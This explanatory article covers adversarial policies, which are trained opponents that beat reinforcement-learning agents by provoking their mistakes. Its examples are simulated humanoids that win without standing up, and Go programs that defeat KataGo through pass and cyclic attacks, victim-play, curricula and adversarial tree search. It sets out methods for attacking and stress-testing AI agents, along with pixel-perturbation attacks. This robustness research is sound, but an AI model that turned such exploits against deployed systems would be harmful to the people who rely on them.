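# Adversarial policies that beat superhuman game agents

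## What is an adversarial policy, and how does it differ from a stronger player?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that beats one opponent by provoking its mistakes. It doesn't have to play well against anyone else. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the term and used opponents that beat simulated humanoid robots, in some games without ever standing up. The best-known case is in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that win more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human professional. The same programs lose to human amateurs.

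A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, so a win alone is not enough to distinguish an adversarial policy from a stronger player. Distinguishing them requires a little game theory.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in every situation. An agent acts by following a policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that its actions earn more reward. The games discussed here are two-player and zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The adversary is an agent trained to beat another agent, called the victim.

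Write $v(\pi, \pi')$ for the average payoff to a player with policy $\pi$ against an opponent with policy $\pi'$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the standard definitions. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, which is the value of the game:

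$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} v(\pi, \pi')$$

The best response to $\pi$, written $b(\pi)$, is the opposing policy $\pi'$ that minimizes $v(\pi, \pi')$. The exploitability of $\pi$ is the shortfall $v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability.

### A worked example

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent that always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always throwing rock averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always throwing scissors averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Mixing the three can't beat the best of them, so always throwing paper is the best response. The value of the game is zero, because a player who throws each hand a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. The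 program's exploitability is the best response's average score minus the value of the game, or 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

Always paper is also a terrible way to play rock-paper-scissors, since always scissors beats it in every single round. And the rock-heavy program beats always scissors, by 0.25 a round. So paper beats the rock-heavy program, the rock-heavy program beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. Game theorists call this pattern non-transitivity: A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, and no ranking from best to worst can describe the three of them. In Go, KataGo stands where the rock-heavy program stands, the adversary is always paper, and a human amateur is always scissors. (The parallel is loose at one corner. Always scissors is itself a freakish policy, whereas the amateur just plays ordinary Go.)

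The example also shows what can go wrong with self-play, the training method behind most strong game programs, in which an agent learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. If each new version learns only to beat the last one, training cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wang and colleagues point out that some idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Gleave and colleagues note that training may settle in a local equilibrium, where neither side gains from a small change of policy but a very different opponent would still win.

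Nobody can check this directly for Go. Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible games, which Timbers and colleagues describe as barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has around $10^{170}$. Researchers can instead train an adversary and measure how well it scores against the victim. The true best response does at least as well, so the adversary's score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

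### Freezing the victim

The rock-heavy program never reacts to losing. If it did, it would throw more scissors, and paper would lose its advantage. As long as the program stays fixed, rock, paper and scissors score an average of 0, 0.25 and −0.25 per round against it. An opponent can discover that paper is best by trying each move often enough, even without knowing that it is playing against anyone.

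Gleave and colleagues make the same move for games with many steps. They start from a two-player Markov game

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to the adversary and to the victim, $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state once both have acted, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. Now fix the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$. The adversary faces a one-player problem with the same states and with transition and reward functions that have the victim built in:

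$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$$

where $a_\nu$ is a draw from $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, the victim's own probabilities in state $s$. To the adversary, the victim's next action is one more thing that happens in the world, on a par with gravity or a roll of the dice. In Go, the adversary places a stone and the "world" returns a board on which the victim has already replied.

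Write $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ for the rewards that the adversary collects at successive steps. Its aim is to make the sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible on average. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve problems of this form. It has to learn by trial, because $T_\alpha$ contains the victim: an attacker may know the rules of the game perfectly and still not know what the victim will do. And the sum counts only results against this one victim. Nothing in it rewards a policy for being sound against other players, so training has no reason to produce a sound one unless soundness happens to be the easiest way to win.

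### What the attacker may do

Security researchers use the phrase "threat model" for the set of powers they grant an attacker. An adversarial policy can only make legal moves, which against KataGo means placing a stone or passing. The victim's policy is assumed to stay fixed throughout. Gleave and colleagues argue that this assumption matches practice, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

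The attacker's remaining power is access to the victim, which differs between the experiments. Gleave and colleagues allow black-box access, in which the attacker can watch the victim's actions without limit but cannot see its weights or internal activity. Wang and colleagues allow gray-box access, in which the attacker can also run the victim's network on any input and read the output, but still cannot see the weights. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use the same gray-box setting in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and point out that the attacker therefore cannot compute gradients through the victim. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would most alter the output. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has gray-box access to it, and KataGo is free to download.

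Most earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents worked by another route. They altered what the agent observed. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took agents trained on Atari video games and changed the pixels on the way from the game to the network. Their method computes, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the network further from the action it currently favours, and then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

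$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ its output and $J$ the loss the attacker tries to increase. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel, too small for a standard 8-bit image file to record, in many cases cut an agent's score by half or more. When the researchers instead allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best attack on a *Pong* agent added a fake ball below the real one.

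Pixel attacks and adversarial policies can both be learned, but an adversarial policy can change what the victim sees only by acting in the shared world. *CIVA* (2026) describes a pixel attack called PA-AD, in which the attacker is a policy trained by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's reward. Its actions are alterations $\delta_t$ to the victim's observations, under a size limit $\|\delta_t\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$. An adversarial policy cannot alter observations directly, and it needs no size limit because the rules of the game already restrict it. Gleave and colleagues give the example of pedestrians and other drivers, who affect the image in a self-driving car's camera by moving about but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, between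 attacks that need access to the victim's observations, actions or reward and attacks that only introduce another agent.

In a borderline case, Lan and colleagues (2022) showed that adding two well-chosen moves to a Go board could make KataGo play badly when it searched little. Wang and colleagues do not accept this as a realistic attack, because the game record then implies that KataGo itself chose a poor move a turn earlier, and an attacker who could force moves on an opponent could make it resign. The objection seems right, and it shows why the legal-moves condition matters, since beating a superhuman program is trivial without it.

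### Telling an exploit from superior skill

Perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so KataGo must have weak points somewhere, and it is no surprise that some policy beats it. Exploitability does not measure how bad those weak points are. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line, which a clever enough opponent could find, is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because both lose every game to their best response. They therefore ask how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance how much training it takes.

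Wang and colleagues therefore track how much compute their adversaries use as well as how often they win. This rules out trivial "attacks" such as training KataGo for longer than its developers did, or letting the attacker's copy search longer per move. But a more efficient training method might one day produce a better Go player than KataGo with far less compute, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. So they also look for non-transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. A player that was simply better than the victim should beat the baseline as well.

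The humanoid adversaries trained for 20 million timesteps, under 3% of the 680 million or more used to train their victims. In Go, one adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and another took 14%. The 14% is substantial, but much of it went to running KataGo at high search settings, and that adversary trained on under 2% as many games as KataGo. Both Go adversaries lost to amateurs, which is better evidence than their smaller training budgets that they were not simply stronger players.

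Win rates alone can't always distinguish an adversarial policy from a stronger player. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in the fighting game *Street Fighter* that froze trained agents one at a time and trained an "exploiter" against each. The exploiters eventually won more than half their games against agents from every training method compared. This proves that the agents were not at equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether the exploiters had found quirks or become better fighters. Only matches against third parties could settle that.

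Non-transitivity alone would not be remarkable. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each beating the one before it and the first beating the last. Those strategies are weak. They hypothesize that cycles are plentiful among middling players and become rare towards the top, where skill decides nearly everything, so the game is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the end. If they are right, cycles should be rare at KataGo's level, and one would not expect to find a cycle that runs from KataGo through a human amateur and back, or at least not to find it easily.

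### Go, and how KataGo plays it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Players usually secure this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both, but a stone played into either eye has no liberties while the other remains open, so neither can be filled first. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it, even though its stones may still be on the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Most rule sets also include a superko rule,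 which prevents endless loops of capture and recapture by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position.

Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround at the end. White also receives a few points, known as komi, for moving second. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches generally use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step. Under these rules, an empty region counts for a player only if it touches that player's stones alone, so one dead enemy stone left inside can keep the region from counting. Wang and colleagues relaxed this slightly in their KataGo matches by removing enemy stones from areas whose surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed on every turn. Players had to capture any other dead stone to stop it from counting.

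When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional with nine handicap stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

KataGo, described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), follows the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. A single neural network takes in the board and has two main outputs, called "heads". The policy head, or policy network, gives a probability for each possible next move. The value head, or value network, estimates the chance of winning. KataGo normally combines both with a tree search, but it can play from the policy network alone at about the level of a weak professional.

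The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every step it gives each move a score and takes the move that scores highest:

$$\text{score} = V + 1.1 \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}{1 + n}$$

$V$ is the mean of the search's estimates for positions after the move, and $P$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move. $n$ is the number of earlier passes that took this move, and $n_{\text{all}}$ is the number that took any move from the same position. The constant 1.1 is KataGo's setting. When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, evaluates it with the network and starts a new pass from the root. After a set number of visits, it plays a move, favouring the moves it visited most.

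The formula balances moves that have looked good against moves that the search has rarely tried, and the policy network's probabilities strongly affect which of the rarely tried moves are searched. Suppose that after 100 passes the favourite move has $P = 0.6$, 79 passes and an average value of 0.55, which gives it a score of about 0.63. A rival has one pass and a value of 0.40. If the policy network gives the rival a probability of 0.05, its score is about 0.68 and the next pass goes to it. If the probability is 0.02, its score is 0.51 and the search stays with the favourite. The search will eventually return to the rival as passes accumulate, but a move with a low probability can wait a long time.

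Self-play trains the network's policy output to match the search's results for each position and its value output to predict the winner. The improved network then guides better searches. Another output predicts the opponent's next move, but Wu added it to help training, and KataGo doesn't use it to choose moves. The search uses the same network to generate moves for both colours. On the opponent's turns it picks whatever is worst for KataGo by KataGo's own estimates, so the simulated opponent is in effect another KataGo. This works very well when the real opponent is also KataGo, as it was in nearly all of the program's training.

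## How did simulated humanoids lose to opponents that never stood up?

Gleave and colleagues developed adversarial policies against simulated robots trained by self-play before the attack was used on KataGo. In one of their games, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The adversary plays the blocker. It drops to the ground, lies in a contorted heap and wins 86% of its games, because the runner falls over without the two touching.

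### The games and the victims

The games and the victims come from Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots have one of two bodies: a Humanoid with 17 powered joints, or a four-legged "Ant" with eight. At each timestep an agent's network receives the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body and the positions of its opponent's joints. It then sets its own joints in motion. Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four games:

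- *You Shall Not Pass*: the runner wins by reaching the finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails.
- *Kick and Defend*: a penalty shootout. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, as long as it has stayed near the goal.
- *Sumo Humans*: two Humanoids meet in a round arena, and a player wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants*: the same contest between two Ants.

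In the original Sumo rules, Bansal and colleagues counted a game as a tie if a player fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues dropped this rule because it would have prevented wins without contact. Under the old rule, the victims had not learned that they could fall without penalty, since each player lost 1,000 points for a tie, the same as for a defeat.

Each victim trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. At first it earned small rewards at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, because a robot moving at random almost never wins. These rewards faded out over the first 10–15% of training, and after that only the result of the game counted. Its opponents were randomly chosen old versions of the other player. When Bansal and colleagues used only the latest version, one side tended to get ahead early and the other never recovered.

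They also noticed that after very long training, agents became good against the opponents they had trained with but did worse against opponents from a separate training run. Training several policies together as a pool made the Humanoids more robust. Gleave and colleagues reply that the victims they attacked do beat a range of opponents, so unfamiliarity with the opponent does not fully explain the failures below.

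In *You Shall Not Pass*, the original reward gave a blocker that stopped the runner 1,000 points if it was standing at the end, but nothing if it was on the ground. Blockers therefore had little reason to get good at winning from the ground, and the runner presumably had little practice against one that did. The adversary is rewarded for stopping the runner even when it does so from the ground.

### Training the adversary

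Gleave and colleagues froze each victim, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and trained an adversary with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm that had also trained the victims. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy. For each action it estimates the advantage $A_t$, which is how much better things went than the policy's average from that situation. It then adjusts the network to increase

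$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(l_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $l_t$ is the probability of the action under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games. The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ was 0.2. Suppose an action with probability 0.10 turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases $L$, but raising it further doesn't increase $L$ any more until the next batch. The policy therefore changes in small steps, which keeps one lucky game from changing it much.

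The adversary received a reward only when the game ended, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It earned nothing for standing up, approaching the runner or going near the ball. Early in training it had very few wins to learn from, because an untrained network moves more or less at random and a random blocker wins less than 1% of its games. Even so, 20 million timesteps of training were enough, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries against each victim from different random starting points, kept the best and measured its results over 1,000 games.

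In *You Shall Not Pass*, the best adversary won 86% of its games, while the normal blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47%. In *Kick and Defend*, the adversary played goalkeeper. It never stood up either, but it beat the typical kicker more often than normal goalkeepers did.

The adversary can't do this in *Sumo Humans*, because a player that falls over loses at once. Instead, it learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the kneeling adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents did. The method worked best where the adversary could put its body in any position without losing.

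### Why the runner falls

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner, which had trained against blockers that run and block, would lose to any unfamiliar opponent. They used two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that applied no force to its joints and so collapsed. Both won less than 1% of their games in *You Shall Not Pass* and in Sumo. A limp body on the floor is not enough to bring the runner down, so the adversary must have found particular positions that do. The evidence from *Kick and Defend* is weaker, because the same two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of their games there.

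The adversary might also win by some physical means that is hard to see. To check, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner, identical to the original except that its observation of the blocker always showed a typical starting position. The masked runner could still trip over the blocker but could not see what the blocker was doing. The table gives the blocker's share of wins.

| | Normal blocker | Adversary |
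|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

Against a normal blocker, losing sight of it hurts the runner, as one would expect. Against the adversary, the masked runner wins 99% of its games. The adversary's body is just as much in the way as before, so nearly all of its success must come through what the runner sees. (The result concerns the runner's observations, and it leaves open whether the adversary has any model of the runner.)

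The results in the table are also non-transitive. The adversary is the better of the two blockers against a runner that can see but by far the worse against one that can't, so neither is better overall. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the games seem to reward skill, and professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. Their other games showed a similar but less clear trend.

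An ideal Bayesian agent, which holds a probability for every possibility, updates it correctly on new evidence and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, could not expect to gain from a blindfold. Gleave and colleagues cite a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Write $U$ for the payoff, $a$ for an action and $o$ for what the agent would see if it looked. Let $a^*$ be the best action for an agent that doesn't look. Once the agent has seen $o$, it can still choose $a^*$, so its best action given $o$ has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a^*$ given $o$. Averaging over everything it might see gives

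$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, o]\right] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The left side is the expected payoff of looking before acting, and the right side is the expected payoff of acting blind. If a blocker guards the left or the right with equal probability, a blind runner gets past half the time and a runner that can see the blocker gets past every time. A runner that sees nothing useful can ignore what it sees and still get past half the time.

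The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so a Bayesian runner that had formed its beliefs entirely on normal blockers might misread a contorted one and do worse by looking, even though it expected looking to help. Seeing more can also hurt a player if its opponent knows this and changes tactics, but both runners in this test faced the same frozen adversary. The masked runner's results show that the original runner would have beaten the adversary 99% of the time if it had acted as though the blocker were standing at its starting position.

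If the adversary works through the victim's observations, it should do better when it controls more of them. Gleave and colleagues tested this by comparing Sumo between Humanoids, whose joint positions contribute 24 numbers to the opponent's observations, with Sumo between Ants, whose joint positions contribute 15. The adversary won far less often in *Sumo Ants*, as predicted. But Ants and Humanoids differ in many other ways. An Ant's four legs make it harder to topple than a Humanoid, which alone could explain the result. Varying the number of visible joints on a single body would have been a cleaner test.

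In the last test, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations in the victim's network, the numbers that pass between its layers, at 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model gives a low likelihood to activations unlike those from normal play. Activations from games against the adversary had the lowest likelihood. On a two-dimensional map, they were also scattered more widely than activations from games against any other opponent.

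This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the network into states it never learned to handle, but that can't be the whole explanation. The opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as abnormal as the adversary's, yet it almost never won in *You Shall Not Pass*. In *Sumo Humans*, some normal opponents from other training runs also produced activations as abnormal as the random opponent's. Unusual activations seem to accompany the failure without being enough to cause it, and the analysis doesn't identify which details of the adversary's pose make the runner fall.

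### Retraining the victim

A natural defense is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues trained one runner only against the adversary and another against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10% against both runners.

The runner that practised only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. The runner that practised against both kept most of its skill, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features of its observations that help against ordinary blockers but an adversary can easily manipulate.

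They then froze the retrained runners and ran the attack again. The new adversaries also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, and did so at least as often as the first adversary had won. They beat the original runner too, so the retraining had not created the weakness.

One can read this pessimistically, since the runner retrained against one attack was still vulnerable to another that took no more effort to find. Gleave and colleagues are more hopeful. The second attack had to use physical contact, so retraining may have stopped the runner from losing through confusion alone, and they propose continuing to retrain it against a growing and varied pool of opponents. One round of defense and counterattack in one game is too little evidence to choose between these readings. Continued retraining would produce a sound runner if every new adversary had to play a little more like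 a real blocker, but not if there were always another easy trick.

These victims were also well below human level. Gleave and colleagues call them state of the art, which was fair for simulated robots at the time, but the kickers failed to score in up to half their games against a limp goalkeeper. Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with each other, not with people. The experiment therefore left open the serious objection that agents this clumsy could have many weaknesses that a more skilful agent would not have.

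### Later attacks on simulated robots

Later researchers mostly changed the adversary's reward. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks from 2021 as pioneering. Wu, Guo and colleagues added a term designed to amplify changes in the victim's behaviour, and Guo, Wu and colleagues trained the adversary to raise its own reward while lowering the victim's.

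The second objective changes the adversary's incentives because Sumo with the original rewards is not quite zero-sum. Both players lose 1,000 points in a tie, so an adversary that maximizes only its own points has no reason to prefer a tie to a loss. If it maximizes its own points minus the victim's, a win is worth 2,000, a loss −2,000 and a tie 0, which makes a tie better than a loss.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, kept this objective and added an imitator, a second network that learns to predict the victim's next action. At every step, the adversary receives this prediction along with its usual observations. Jiang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, a large language model, to write the reward. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary on each. GPT-4o then picked the best function based on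 the training results and revised it. A further stage of training focused on moments when a single bad action would hurt the victim most.

Both groups compared their attacks with that of Gleave and colleagues. The table gives win rates from Bui and colleagues and attack success rates from Jiang and colleagues.

| Game | Original attack, as run by Bui and colleagues | Attack with an imitator | Original attack, as run by Jiang and colleagues | Attack with GPT-4o rewards |
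|---|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 56% | 67% | 51% | 85% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 48% | 89% | 68% | 91% |
| *Sumo Humans* | 22% | 72% | 37% | 65% |

The new attacks beat the old one in every row, but the comparison is less reliable than it looks. Gleave and colleagues reported 86% in *You Shall Not Pass*, which matches the best of the newer attacks, but neither later group came close to that figure with the same method. Part of the gap may be because Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries. In Sumo, Bui and colleagues remark that a victim can easily draw by dropping to the ground untouched, which suggests that they kept the original tie rule. If so, some of the games they count as draws would have been wins under the rule Gleave and colleagues used.

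The GPT-4o rewards also make it harder to tell an adversarial policy from a better player. The reward for *Sumo Humans* encourages the adversary to stay upright, control the ring and unbalance its opponent, which is roughly what a coach would ask of a sumo wrestler. An adversary trained this way may win partly through ordinary skill.

Bui and colleagues also reversed the masking test, blinding the adversary by replacing everything it saw of the victim with zeros. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the original attack still won 48% of its games, down from 56%, so most of its success didn't depend on reacting to the runner. In *Sumo Humans*, its win rate fell from 22% to zero. The adversary with an imitator still won 66% of its games there, but it wasn't fully blind, because it still received the imitator's predictions of what the victim would do.

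Their attempt at defense went better than the first one. A runner that practised against a mixture of the imitator-based adversary and the normal blocker won 88% of its games against that adversary and 72% against the normal blocker, up from 33% and 62% for the original runner. Retraining therefore does not have to weaken a victim's ordinary play. However, both opponents existed before the retraining, and the runners of Gleave and colleagues had also done well until they faced a new adversary.

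*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains adversaries that are bystanders rather than opponents and take no part in the victims' task. The bystanders earn reward when the victims suffer damage or delay, and they learn to estimate this reward from the part of the scene they can observe. They cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and by 80% and 40% in two simulated driving scenes. Nobody has shown that this approach works on humanoids, where a victim may see only one other body.

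*Keep on Going* (2025) aims to make humanoids sturdier by training a movement policy, the victim, together with an attacker that tries to make it fail. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, the attacker may stop improving, and the victim then overfits to a weak attacker. Withstanding the attacker in training may therefore show only that the attacker was weak. The paper proposes giving the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures.

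By 2026, humanoid self-play had moved onto real robots. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained boxing policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Letting the policies control the joints directly led to constant falls, so the researchers limited them to movements learned from recordings of professional boxers, which greatly reduced the falls. This limit might also protect a boxer against confusing opponents by ruling out the wild movements that make a victim fall over, but an attacker would not have to move like a boxer.

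Yin and colleagues judged their policies partly by win rates against policies from other training methods. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), which also includes humanoid boxing, pits its final policy against itself and its own earlier versions. Neither comparison reveals much about how exploitable the policies are, because the opponents were all trained to box well. The runner in *You Shall Not Pass* had also trained against old versions of its normal opponent, and it still lost to an adversary that never stood up. A more informative test would freeze the finished boxer and train a new adversary against it.

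## How is an adversary trained against a Go program that looks ahead?

The humanoid victims chose each action directly from what they observed. KataGo also searches ahead, so a trap that would fool its network alone may fail when the search explores the moves that spring it. Wang and colleagues therefore gave their adversary a tree search too. They used KataGo's training method with two main changes. The adversary plays its training games against a frozen KataGo instead of against itself, and its search uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

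### Victim-play

The adversary's network is much smaller than the KataGo network it attacks. Both are stacks of blocks, and each block computes a set of features, called channels, for every point on the board. The adversary's network has 6 blocks and 96 channels, while KataGo's has 40 blocks and 256 channels, so evaluating a position with KataGo's network takes nearly 50 times as much arithmetic.

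The adversary's weights start out random because an attacker with gray-box access can't copy KataGo's weights, and because Wang and colleagues wanted the adversary to explore odd strategies instead of becoming a stronger Go player. Two other runs suggest that the starting point matters. Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the victim's own weights, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. They don't rule out that it would have improved later. Wang and colleagues started another adversary from an early KataGo network and trained it against a KataGo they had patched to stop it from passing too soon. This adversary learned to set up seki, a standoff in which whichever player moves first loses stones. The patched KataGo couldn't pass, so it had to move first and lost stones. The adversary lost to the unpatched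 KataGo.

Training alternates between playing games and updating the network, as in self-play. The adversary runs a 600-visit search before each move. Each position where it was the adversary's turn goes into the training data, along with the search result and the game's winner. Wang and colleagues leave out the positions where it was KataGo's turn, because the network would otherwise learn to imitate KataGo. They call this training procedure victim-play.

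A random network loses practically every game against a strong opponent, so wins and losses alone would teach it very little at first. KataGo's training method helps because the network also learns to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end. The adversary can therefore learn something about Go even from games it loses.

### The curriculum

Wang and colleagues also made the early opponents easier. KataGo's developers have published saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, from its whole training history. The adversary starts against an old checkpoint and moves on to a stronger opponent when its win rate passes a threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this progression a curriculum.

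The first adversary faced six KataGo checkpoints, none of which used search. The earliest came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the last was the strongest network available. The adversary moved to the next one each time it won more than 50% of its games. It learned the pass attack, which gets KataGo to pass and so end the game while KataGo is behind. The project's web page *Pass attack* explains that this attack stops working once KataGo searches even a little. The researchers patched KataGo against it so that the next adversary would not get stuck learning the same thing.

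The curriculum for the second adversary had 28 stages. It began with a very early checkpoint whose network was as small as the adversary's and went through eleven checkpoints without search. After that, the opponent was always the strongest network, and its search roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The threshold for moving on rose from 50% to 75% at the 2-visit stage. This run produced the cyclic attack, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

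Early in training, the adversary beat the first checkpoint with methods that differed from its final attack and did not work well against later checkpoints. As it got better at beating the later checkpoints, it got worse against the first. Tseng and colleagues note that the adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against victims with a lot of search.

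An adversary can fail to improve if the difficulty rises too fast. In one set of experiments, researchers trained new adversaries against versions of KataGo that had practised against the cyclic attack. They moved one adversary directly to a new victim with 64 visits, where it won 3% of its games and showed no sign of improving. It did better after they lowered the victim to 4 visits and raised the number from there.

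Tseng and colleagues mostly stopped at 512 visits and usually raised the threshold to 90% for the last stages. Each doubling of the victim's visits makes training games take much more compute, so it helps to learn more from the opponent that searches less before moving on. Several of these adversaries still won many games against victims with 65,536 visits, so the most compute-intensive stages of the original curriculum may have been unnecessary. But those adversaries had all started from earlier ones that had trained against heavier search, and their success may come from that earlier training.

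### Searching against one particular opponent

KataGo's search uses its own network to choose moves for both players. If the adversary searched the same way, it would predict KataGo's moves with its own network, which plays weak and very strange Go. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced ordinary search with adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). Timbers and colleagues independently used a similar search in their approximate best response method.

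Let $x$ be a position in the search tree and $c$ a position reached from $x$ by one legal move. The formula given earlier for KataGo's search adds the move's average value, $\bar{V}(c)$, to a bonus, $E(c)$, for moves that are promising but rarely tried. The average is from the point of view of the player running the search. The table shows how each kind of search chooses moves as it goes down the tree.

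| Player to move at $x$ | Ordinary search | A-MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| The player running the search | the $c$ with the highest $\bar{V}(c) + E(c)$ | the $c$ with the highest $\bar{V}_A(c) + E_A(c)$ |
| The opponent | the $c$ with the lowest $\bar{V}(c) - E(c)$ | a random draw of $c$ from $\pi_v(\cdot \mid x)$ |

Here $\pi_v(\cdot \mid x)$ is the victim policy network's probability distribution over possible replies. A-MCTS samples a reply from this distribution instead of looking for the reply that is worst for the adversary, as ordinary search does. The adversary's network evaluates positions and suggests moves only on the adversary's turns.

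The subscript $A$ means that $\bar{V}_A$ and $E_A$ do not count positions where it is the victim's turn, unless the game is over. This is presumably because the adversary's network trains only on its own turns and may evaluate the other positions poorly. The adversary's final choice of move uses the same count.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second row of the table matters. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins 98% of the time if the victim ignores it and 1% of the time if the victim answers it. The victim's policy network ignores the trap with probability 0.95. The adversary could also play a sound move that wins 10% of the time.

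Ordinary search, given enough visits, settles on the victim's best reply, which is to answer. It values the trap at 0.01 and plays the sound move. A-MCTS draws "ignore" about 95 times in 100, so its average comes out near

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.9315$$

and it sets the trap. Ordinary search is right about a perfect opponent, but the adversary isn't playing one. The trap is better than the sound move as long as the victim ignores it more than about 9% of the time.

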